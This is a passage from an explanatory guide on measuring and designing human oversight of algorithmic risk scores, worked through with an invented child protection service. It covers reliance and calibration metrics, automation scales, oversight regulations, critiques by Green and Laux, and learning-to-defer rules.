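relative AI reliance = switches from wrong to right / cases where the assessor was first wrong and the tool right = 90 / 120 = 75%

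Relative self-reliance is the share of right judgements that survive wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept / cases where the assessor was first right and the tool wrong = 32 / 80 = 40%

The catch rate depends on both skill and firmness. Assessors were initially right in 80 of the tool's 118 errors (68%) and kept their answer in 40% of those, which gives a catch rate of 27% (68% × 40%). If they had kept their answer in all 80, the catch rate would have been 68% and final accuracy 93.2%. Raising accuracy further would require them to notice errors they share with the tool, or to accept its advice in the 30 cases where they wrongly rejected it.

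A single catch rate can also hide which errors assessors correct. If the 118 errors were split in the same proportion as the service's yearly figures, about 24 would be missed harms and 94 would be false alarms. If 30 of the 32 corrections were of false alarms, assessors would have caught only two of the 24 missed harms, or 8%. A service that cares more about missed harms should calculate the measures separately for flagged and unflagged reports.

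Measured catch rates can be far below what a planner might assume. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, participants correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the American food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. A service should not use the 80% figure as its catch rate, because correcting an error that software has pointed out is a different task from noticing that the software is wrong.

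Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together. An assessor who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. One who switched to the tool's answer at random in 70% of disagreements would score about 70% and 30%. Random switching at any rate gives a total of about 100%, so a higher total is a sign that assessors can tell good advice from bad. The audit's total is 115%. Its assessors switched in 75% of the disagreements where they should have and in 60% of those where they should not have.

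This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI system's advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They concluded that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but people who switched to the AI's answer at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored almost the same. With explanations, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%, a total of 108%, which suggests some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

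Improving one measure can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only the rise would have suggested that people were using the AI system better, without showing that they were also giving up more of their own correct answers.

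### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

Assessors can lose accuracy by following the tool too often, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI system when it disagrees with the person's first judgement. In the audit, the assessors follow the tool in 138 of the 200 cases where it disagrees with their first judgement, so their reliance level is 69%.

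The method compares real decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses the first judgement or the tool's result, whichever is more likely to be right.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Accuracy of always following the tool or always keeping the first judgement, whichever is better | 88.2% |
| Benchmark | Best accuracy from choosing between them case by case | 96.2% |
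| Benchmark at the observed reliance level | Best accuracy while following the tool in 69% of disagreements | 94.4% |
| Observed | Accuracy of the final decisions | 88.4% |

The tool is right in only 120 of the 200 disagreements, so anyone who follows it in 138 must follow it into at least 18 errors. That is why accuracy at the observed reliance level can't exceed 94.4%. The possible gain over the baseline is 96.2 − 88.2 = 8.0 percentage points, and the two losses are shares of it:

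reliance loss = (96.2 − 94.4) / 8.0 = 22.5%

discrimination loss = (94.4 − 88.4) / 8.0 = 75%

The assessors achieved the remaining 2.5%. Telling them to trust the tool less would at best address the smaller loss. They mainly need help recognising which results to reject.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from an American law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that overreliance prevented explanations from improving people's answers. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI system too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

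The audit's 96.2% benchmark assumes that an ideal assessor could always tell who was right, but some errors can't be detected from the file. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group.

Splitting cases into groups can change whether reliance looks excessive. Suppose 60 of the 200 disagreements concern families with no earlier records, and that assessors are right in 50 of these and the tool in 10. In the other 140, the tool is right in 110 and the assessors in 30. Someone who knew only which group a case belonged to should keep the first judgement for families without records and follow the tool for the rest. Final accuracy would be 92.2%, and the right reliance level would be 140 out of 200, or 70%. The assessors' 69% looked excessive against the hindsight benchmark of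 60%, but it is almost exactly right by this standard. Their problem would be almost entirely that they followed the tool in the wrong cases.

The method also allows other scoring rules, so the protection service could repeat these calculations with a missed harm counted as nine false alarms.

### Which measures researchers use

Researchers have not agreed on what to call overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, and eight measured underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance.

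The review identifies three views of appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies take the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision, so following any wrong advice counts as overreliance. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which the review calls the appropriateness view. It ignores cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start. The remaining two take a dominance view, which considers whether the tool's influence helps or harms the person's decision.

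The choice greatly changes the result in the invented audit. The review's appendix also gives a formula for overreliance that divides by all initial disagreements, which produces another result.

| Way of counting overreliance | Calculation | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results followed, out of all wrong results (traditional) | 86 / 118 | 73% |
| Right judgements abandoned, out of those that met a wrong result (appropriateness) | 48 / 80 | 60% |
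| Right judgements abandoned, out of all disagreements (formula in the review's appendix) | 48 / 200 | 24% |

A supplier could therefore quote 24% and a critic 73% for the same assessors, and both figures would be calculated correctly. The labels can also be confusing. In 90 cases of the audit, assessors started out wrong and switched to the correct advice, which counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view but as appropriate under the other two.

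The catch rate and relative self-reliance are the most useful pair of measures for a service. The catch rate shows what share of the tool's errors assessors stop from reaching the people in the reports. Relative self-reliance shows how often assessors keep a correct judgement when the tool's advice is wrong. The two measures equal 100% minus the traditional and appropriateness figures for overreliance, respectively. A service should also publish the number of cases behind each percentage.

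The published results are less useful as targets because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, and most measured single encounters with a system rather than months of use. Raees and Papangelis also note that the measures rely on a fixed right answer, which suits a classification exercise better than many real decisions.

### Measuring confidence

To detect overconfidence, an auditor has to record what assessors believe, but general questions about trust are a weak substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

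It is better to ask assessors for their confidence as a percentage in each case. Before the score appears, the assessor states how likely their own judgement is to be right. After it appears, they state how likely the tool's result is to be right. The seven-point scale that Schemmer and colleagues used for self-confidence can show a change in confidence, but a rating of six out of seven can't be compared with a success rate.

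The auditor then groups cases by stated confidence. If group k contains n(k) of the N cases, with average confidence c(k) and actual accuracy a(k), then:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (n(k) / N) × |c(k) − a(k)|

Suppose assessors in the invented audit gave these answers about their first judgements:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 7 points too confident |
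| 80% | 300 | 252 | 84% | 4 points too cautious |
| 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points too cautious |

The assessors are overconfident when they feel sure and underconfident when they feel unsure. These errors nearly cancel out in the averages, which are 83.5% for confidence and 84.2% for accuracy, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.7 percentage points. The assessors might therefore reject good advice in cases they find easy and accept bad advice in cases they find difficult.

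For confidence in the tool, an auditor should also calculate calibration error separately for cases where the tool agrees with the assessor's first judgement and cases where it disagrees. For example, an assessor who has learned that the tool is right 88.2% of the time, and states that figure in every case, has an overall calibration error of zero. But in the audit, the tool is right in 762 of the 800 cases where it agrees with the first judgement (95%) and in only 120 of the 200 where it disagrees (60%). The assessor is therefore overconfident in the tool by 28 percentage points when they disagree, and these are the only cases in which that confidence can change the decision.

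### Limits of the measures

The audit depended on knowing the right answer, but a service may have to wait years to learn it. The Colorado tool, for example, made predictions two years ahead, and both the tool and the staff may change in that time. Some harm is never discovered, especially in families that nobody visits, and these missing cases also distort the data that developers use to retrain a tool.

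Successful interventions also distort measured overreliance. A random sample of 1,000 reports from the invented service would include about 56 correct flags. If assessors visited all 56 families and prevented harm in half of them, the records would wrongly count those 28 flags as false alarms. The tool would appear to have made 146 errors instead of 118, and assessors would appear to have followed 114 of them instead of 86. Measured overreliance would rise from 73% to 78% because the assessors had prevented harm. To reduce this distortion, a panel of experienced staff could judge the cases without seeing the score or the outcome, though the panel may share the assessors' blind spots.

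Even 1,000 cases provide little evidence about individual assessors. For the whole group, the 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from about 30% to 51%. If 20 assessors handled 50 cases each, each would meet only about four in which their initial answer was right and the tool was wrong. An assessor who keeps the right answer 40% of the time on average has a 13% chance of switching to the tool's wrong answer in all four. Two or three of 20 equally good assessors would therefore score 0% by chance, and it would be unfair to discipline them for it. Seeded cases can supply more of the tool's errors, provided that assessors can't tell which cases are seeded.

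Recording a first judgement may also change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and note that in many real decisions people make no separate judgement before seeing the AI system's advice. A service could ask for first judgements in a random sample of cases and compare the override rate in those cases with the rate in the rest. If the rates differ, the audit's results do not describe ordinary work.

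A service that keeps collecting first judgements can also use them to track changes in assessors' unaided performance. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically without AI and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. They have tried this measure only in a computer simulation, but it is easy to apply. If the accuracy of the assessors' first judgements fell from 84.2% to 82.2% in a year, their unaided performance would be declining by two percentage points a year. They might be losing skill, or making less effort because they know a score is about to appear, so the service should also test them on some cases in which no score follows.

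## Setting the level of human intervention during development

Before developers can measure how assessors use a risk score, they have to decide what assessors must do with it. This choice affects how they build the software. If unflagged reports close automatically unless someone objects, the tool needs an alert and a way to reopen cases. If assessors must judge each report for themselves, it needs a form that withholds the score until they have done so. Changing the level of intervention later means rebuilding the tool and retraining its users.

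### Rating each decision

One tool usually informs several decisions, and they rarely need the same level of human intervention. The developer therefore starts by listing every decision the tool's score can change, including minor ones such as the order in which assessors open their files. For each decision, the developer and the service estimate how serious an error would be, how often following the tool would cause one, how much time a person would have to prevent it, and whether anyone could undo it.

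The hypothetical protection service might produce these ratings:

| Decision (invented service) | Worst likely error | Can anyone undo it? | Errors if staff always follow the tool | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which assessors read the day's reports | An urgent report waits a few hours | Mostly | Not measured | Minutes |
| Closing an unflagged report | Someone stays in danger | Not once harm occurs | 240 of 8,500 (2.8%) | Two days |
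| Visiting a flagged household | A needless, distressing visit | Partly | 940 of 1,500 (63%) | Two days |
| Asking a court to remove someone from the home | A family separated without cause | Partly, and slowly | Unknown, because the tool does not predict this | Hours |

A visit made on the tool's recommendation alone is about 22 times as likely to be a mistake as a closure made the same way. But if one missed harm is as bad as nine false alarms, a year's 240 wrong closures are as bad as 2,160 false alarms, compared with the 940 needless visits that actually occur. A developer who looked only at error rates would leave the closures unchecked, even though their mistakes do more harm in total.

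The next step is to choose who must act on each decision and what they may change. The hypothetical service lets the software sort the day's reports while a supervisor watches the waiting times. An assessor must read every unflagged report before it is closed, and can cancel a recommended visit but has to explain why. The service hides the score from staff who prepare court applications, because nobody has tested whether the score helps with that work.

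The developer then records the ratings, the evidence for them, the options rejected and the person who approved the choice. The record should also name, before launch, the findings that would change the choice, so that bad results are harder to explain away later. For closures, the service might require a second assessor if first assessors catch fewer than 30% of the missed harms among seeded cases. It might also reconsider the choice if the time available per file falls below ten minutes, or if managers want to use the tool for a new group of people.

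### Scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale to describe how people and machines divide work.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
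| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person |

For a risk tool, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens to reports that nobody reviews. If an assessor is ill for a week at level 5, unflagged reports pile up and a supervisor notices. At level 6, the tool closes those reports anyway, so there is no backlog to alert the supervisor.

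Because a single scale can't describe a tool that automates only some parts of a job, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the invented service, the software collects earlier police reports and computes the score without help, suggests a decision by flagging some reports, and leaves the visit to people.

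Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to find out how more automation affects the people using it. They combined stage and level into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. A higher degree improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse, and they also had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

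Many risk tools both analyze information and suggest actions. A score of 14% with a summary of the family's history is analysis, while "close this report" is a suggested action. A flag falls between the two, because it gives no instruction but staff know what action it implies. A developer who is unsure whether assessors need a recommendation has some reason to leave it out.

The trade-off depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose adding a recommendation makes assessors in the invented service 2 percentage points more accurate when the tool is right, but 13 points less accurate when it is wrong. This improves average accuracy only if the tool is right in more than 13 / (13 + 2) = 87% of cases. At 88.2%, the recommendation barely improves average accuracy, and it would do harm overall if the extra errors were mostly missed harms.

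Designers shouldn't expect the experiments to supply numbers like these, because individual studies of automation levels have produced inconsistent trends. The engineer David Kaber questioned whether the scales are much use in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could answer some of those concerns. For a caseworker's tool, the research gives a plausible direction for the effect, but the developer still has to measure its size.

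### Three schemes that tie human involvement to risk

Governments and researchers have also proposed rules for setting the level of human intervention according to a decision's risk. Under the 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, organisations place a decision on a grid by rating the probability and severity of harm as high or low. They then choose between a human in the loop, a human over the loop who supervises and can take control, and no human in the loop. They also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, and make the final choice using their own judgement.

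Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, is stricter. It sorts decisions into four impact levels according to how serious, reversible and lasting their effects are. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels, there must be specific points of human intervention and a person must make the final decision, according to the 2021 wording quoted in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

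*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates a system's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Consequence covers the severity and probability of harm and whether anyone could detect the error in time. Together, the two ratings determine a risk tier. The highest tier calls for a human-in-command, medium to medium-high risk for a human-in-the-loop, and low to medium risk for a human-on-the-loop. Because the paper's human-in-command has the final say on individual decisions, the role involves much more casework than it does under the EU expert group's definition, where a director holds it.

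Applied to the invented service as if the software acted on its own results, the schemes give different answers:

| Decision (invented service) | Singapore | Canada | Kandikatla and Radeljić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the day's reports | Low probability, low severity: people may stay out of the loop | Lowest level: software may decide | High influence, low consequence: human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop |
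| Closing an unflagged report | Low probability, high severity: a judgement for the service | Upper levels: a person decides | High influence, high consequence: human-in-command |
| Visiting a flagged household | High probability, lower severity: a judgement for the service | Second level, if the visit is brief and does little lasting harm: software may decide | High influence, medium consequence: human-in-the-loop |

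Canada's rules differ most from Kandikatla and Radeljić's approach on visits. Canada's levels are based on the effect of a decision rather than the tool's error rate, so software could send staff to 940 households a year unnecessarily, without anyone approving the visits. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a person approve each visit first. Their approach suits this service better, although Canada's rules would also require approval for a service that considered visits more harmful than this one does.

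Sorting reports exposes a gap in Kandikatla and Radeljić's mapping, because they place medium risk in two tiers and do not explain how to choose between them. They also treat lending inconsistently, assigning credit approval to a human-in-the-loop in their general discussion but ending their worked example of a bank loan with a human-in-command.

A larger problem is that the tool's influence depends on the oversight arrangement the developer is trying to choose. A team could describe the score as one factor among many, rate its influence as low, and so justify light oversight. The rating should instead be based on how assessors respond to the score. In the earlier audit of the invented service, assessors followed the tool in 69% of the cases where it contradicted their first judgement, which is hard to call low influence. Before launch, the team could measure this in a trial on old cases.

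*Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla, 2026), a later concept paper that no journal has reviewed, adds the tool's measured performance to the assessment. It rates accuracy above 90% as low risk and 80% to 89% as medium, with similar bands for the share of harms found and the share of flags that are correct. The worked example uses the worst of these ratings. By that standard, the invented tool is high risk because it finds only 70% of harms and only 37% of its flags are correct. Judged by accuracy alone, it would be medium risk, and a tool that never flagged anything would be low risk. The paper recommends adjusting the thresholds to each field. It is unclear what oversight a high-risk tool requires, because the text specifies a human-in-command while the diagram shows a human-in-the-loop.

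None of the schemes is good enough to apply mechanically. Canada's approach provides a sensible minimum for irreversible decisions, because developers estimate error rates from past cases and those rates may not hold next year. Probability and influence can then justify more human involvement, as they do for the service's visits.

### Choices within human-in-the-loop

All these schemes provide only a label, so the developer still has to choose between a quick sign-off and an independent judgement. The manual may require independent judgement even though the schedule leaves time only for a sign-off. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding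 whether it shows an offence. Similarly, checking that the software has matched the right family takes a minute, while judging whether a child is safe may take an afternoon.

The developer also has to decide whether assessors may raise a risk level, lower it, or both. Spain's VioGén let police officers raise the level but not lower it. A less rigid rule would let one assessor add a flag but require two assessors to remove a flag.

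Adding reviewers helps only if there is a suitable rule for combining their views. The EDPS describes two ways of applying the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a decision. When reviewers work in sequence, the second sees the first one's conclusion, which allows reflection but may also sway the second reviewer. When they work in parallel, each assesses the case without knowing the other's view. The AI Act requires two people for one use, which is confirming a match from remote biometric identification. Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that there should be at least three reviewers if the aim is greater accuracy, because combining only two judgements almost always adds little.

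The invented service can test this with its audit results. When those results are scaled up to a year, a single assessor corrects 320 of the tool's 1,180 errors and wrongly overrides 300 of its 8,820 right results. Suppose that every assessor performs like this and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who can override (invented service) | Tool errors corrected | Right results overridden | Change in total errors |
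|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 320 | 300 | 20 fewer |
| Either of two | 553 | 590 | 37 more |
| Two who agree | 87 | 10 | 77 fewer |
| Majority of three | 213 | 30 | 183 fewer |

Three people do best overall, as Laux would expect. But the rule matters as much as the number of people, because two assessors can do better or worse than one depending on the rule. The count also gives all errors equal weight, whereas a service worried mainly about missed harms might accept the "either of two" rule for adding flags, since it corrects the most errors. Real colleagues share training and read the same file, so their mistakes overlap and the gains would be smaller than in the table.

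Finally, the service must decide when assessors have to give written reasons. Many agencies require them only when someone overrides the tool. Green lists this requirement and supervisor approval among the mechanisms that researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons for overrides helps managers learn why people disagree with the tool, but it also makes agreeing quicker than overriding. If each reason takes five minutes to write, explaining the invented service's 620 overrides would take about 52 hours a year, and explaining all 10,000 decisions would take about 833 hours. The service could compromise by asking for reasons for every override and every closure, because unexamined agreement is most dangerous in closures.

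### When human involvement is legally too thin

In Europe, the amount of human involvement can also determine which law applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency can't avoid the restriction just by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of the article would allow it. The guidance requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

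The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the person affected could have lost the protection of Article 22 just because two companies had divided the work.

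A supplier of risk scores therefore can't assume that an assessor's signature takes its product outside Article 22. The judgment concerned a score passed to a separate organisation, so it applies less clearly to a tool that an agency runs itself. The court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so assessors who follow the tool in 69% of disagreements might or might not meet that threshold.

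Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR as long as people can contest them. But it keeps tighter limits on decisions involving sensitive data (such as health records), which a protection service would often use.

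The definition of meaningful oversight is less settled. Green found three common elements in policies that use the word "meaningful": the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the tool works, and considers all the relevant information. None of the policies defined the term precisely. Some guidance also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because an agency could pass it by overriding results at random. Better evidence would be the time assessors spend on a file, the records they open besides the score, and the judgements they enter before seeing the score.

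The AI Act avoids part of this problem because its oversight duties for high-risk systems also cover tools that only advise. If an agency's assessors make the decisions themselves, the agency may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still have to show that the assessors can oversee the tool.

### Twelve assumptions to check

A design can satisfy the law and still depend on people doing something they can't. The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight and illustrates each with a case. The assumptions concern the technology, how people interact with it, and how people behave.

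| Assumption | Case in the EDPS report |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence judgement | Wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms |
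| A supervised decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed reoffending scores that they were free to reject |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change how England's exam regulator used its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control they had little training on |
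| Operators have the means to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides of a profiling tool |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of treatment |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in interpreting partner-violence scores |
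| Operators are able to do it | A safety driver was watching a television show when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators want to reduce risk | Australia's Robodebt scheme put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy |

The cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Some also apply less well to casework, because a pilot has seconds to react and an assessor may have two days. For a risk tool, the most useful entries are those about authority, workload and targets, because a developer can check them by interviewing future users and their managers. For example, if a manager plans to question every cancelled visit, assessors have less freedom than the software allows.

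The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were running by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Developers can apply this by working out what would happen if assessors accepted every result. In the invented service, 240 people would remain in danger and 940 households would receive needless visits. If that would be unacceptable even for a month, the service's safety depends on the share of errors that assessors catch, and developers need evidence of that share before launch.

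### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that oversight policies have made this dependence worse. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required meaningful human input. All three approaches assume that people can correct a tool's errors, but Green concludes that most research contradicts this. Agencies can adopt poor tools because a person is nominally in control, and the blame for mistakes moves from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

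Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong match from a facial recognition system. The technology companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they had chosen to use such a tool.

Green also sees a contradiction when agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. In another example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consult a risk score at sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence.

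Green's alternative moves the main check to the decision to adopt the tool. An agency would first have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the task. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the tool's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool can largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. In between, people also decide by default, and the tool may contribute only if rigorous research shows that it helps. The agency would run experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and an elected body or the public would have to approve its report. In the invented service, decisions about closing reports and visiting families need considerable discretion, so the agency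 would need such evidence before using the tool for them.

In the Colorado trial, which came after Green's paper, child protection teams who saw a risk score reduced harm to children. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too strong. Green holds that if a tool leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the tool. The Colorado tool left out the current allegation, but workers considered it themselves. The trial also supports Green's demand for evidence, because only testing could show that this arrangement worked.

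Testing lay people first could lead an agency to reject a useful tool, because they might fail with one that experienced workers could use well. Green recommends starting with lay people because such experiments are quick and cheap, but accepts that an agency could test only practitioners. Testing only practitioners is the better choice for a tool that depends on professional knowledge.

Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is plausible but harder to establish. The survey shows what the policies require, and the cases show officials using oversight as a defence, but neither shows how many bad tools agencies would have rejected without the rules.

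### Laux's principles for fallible overseers

Laux accepts that overseers often fail and asks how to design institutions with that in mind. He borrows from a theory of democracy in which people can trust a government because its rules account for officials who may be incompetent or self-interested. He separates overseers who can shape a decision before it is made, such as assessors, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

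Laux derives six principles from this theory. The service must justify its use of the tool and show that its overseers can do their job. It should rotate its auditors so that they do not come to depend on the organisation they audit. Groups should make important decisions, and no oversight body should have unlimited powers. People affected should be able to challenge a decision, and the service should publish how its oversight works and how well it performs. In the invented service, a family that objected to a visit could appeal to someone outside the assessor's team, and the annual report would give the catch rate for missed harms.

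These principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years is harder to influence, but may have only just learned how the tool works. Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives where they apply, but is less sure that group decisions will make overseers more competent. The EDPS warns that such safeguards may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. A second assessor with the same closure target as the first may repeat the first one's mistake.

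Laux's approach is compatible with Green's, and he supports the demand for evidence where workable benchmarks exist. But he notes that benchmarks are easier to agree on for safety than for fairness, so a service could measure missed harms and still be unable to prove that its oversight is fair. Green's process gives more weight to whether the tool should be used at all, while Laux offers more guidance on supervising people once it is in use. A developer needs both, because a good appeal system would not make the hypothetical tool's flags more accurate, and a successful trial would not stop managers from later halving the time per file.

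## Deciding which cases a person must review

In the hypothetical protection service, assessors read all 8,500 unflagged reports before closing them. At ten minutes each, this takes more than 1,400 hours a year, which they could spend on flagged families. The service can write a review rule that gives some reports more attention than others, as long as the rule meets the legal minimum for human involvement. To write it, the service must estimate how likely the tool is to be wrong about a case and how likely a person is to notice the error.

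### Chow's reject rule

In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out one of the oldest review rules, which sets when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it, for example by passing it to a person. The machine should reject the character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a manual check, that ratio is 0.1, and the machine should pass on any character for which its best guess has less than a 90% probability of being right.

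The same reasoning works when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose the invented service values a missed harm at €50,000, a needless visit at €1,000 and a review at €100. If a report has probability p of ending in harm, the expected loss is p × €50,000 from closing it and (1 − p) × €1,000 from ordering a visit. A review costs less than either when p is between 0.2% and 90%, a range that could include almost every report.

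The range is so wide because Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to each rejection. Setting that cost at €100 assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right answer.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed penalty for handing a case to a person with an estimate of that person's accuracy. They called this approach learning to defer. The model can then keep a low-confidence case if the person would probably do worse, and hand over a fairly high-confidence case if people almost never get that kind of case wrong.

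*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the problem formally. A model that sorts cases into n categories gets one extra option, "defer". A wrong prediction by the model costs 1, and deferring costs α if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed consultation cost β. The best policy is therefore to defer when:

α × P(expert wrong | case) + β < P(model wrong | case)

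With α = 1 and β = 0.02, the model should keep a case if its own chance of error is 20% and the expert's is 25%. It should defer the case to the expert if its own chance of error is 10% and the expert's is only 3%.

Developers can't train a model to minimise this cost directly, because error counts change in jumps and standard training methods need a smooth function. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proposes a smooth substitute and shows that, given enough data, minimising it produces the best deferral policy. The method needs only samples of the expert's decisions to learn both a classifier and a rule for when to defer. The references in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) include later work on controlling each expert's workload and on conditions that change over time.

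### A deferral algorithm step by step

An agency that buys a risk tool usually can't retrain it. CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, avoids this problem by using only the tool's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed it for medical images. The procedure has five steps:

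1. Collect past cases with the tool's score, the clinician's own opinion and the true outcome.
2. Divide them into four groups by outcome and opinion, and estimate how the scores are distributed in each group.
3. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients correctly identified. The remaining 1 − λ goes to specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.
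4. For each score, calculate how the weighted total would change if the clinician decided instead of the tool. This change is called the advantage.
5. Defer to the clinician wherever the advantage is positive.

For an unflagged report in the invented service, the advantage of deferring to an assessor is:

λ × (harms the assessor would find / all harms) − (1 − λ) × (false alarms the assessor would raise / all harmless reports)

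Suppose the 8,500 unflagged reports consist of a low band of 5,000 with 25 missed harms and a middle band of 3,500 with 215. Assessors working without the score would find 68% of the harms in each band and wrongly flag 13.6% of the harmless reports, the same rates as in their first judgements in the earlier audit. Let λ be 0.5.

| Band (invented service) | Harms found, out of 800 | False alarms raised, out of 9,200 | Advantage | Decision |
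|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 677 | −0.026 | Keep the tool's result |
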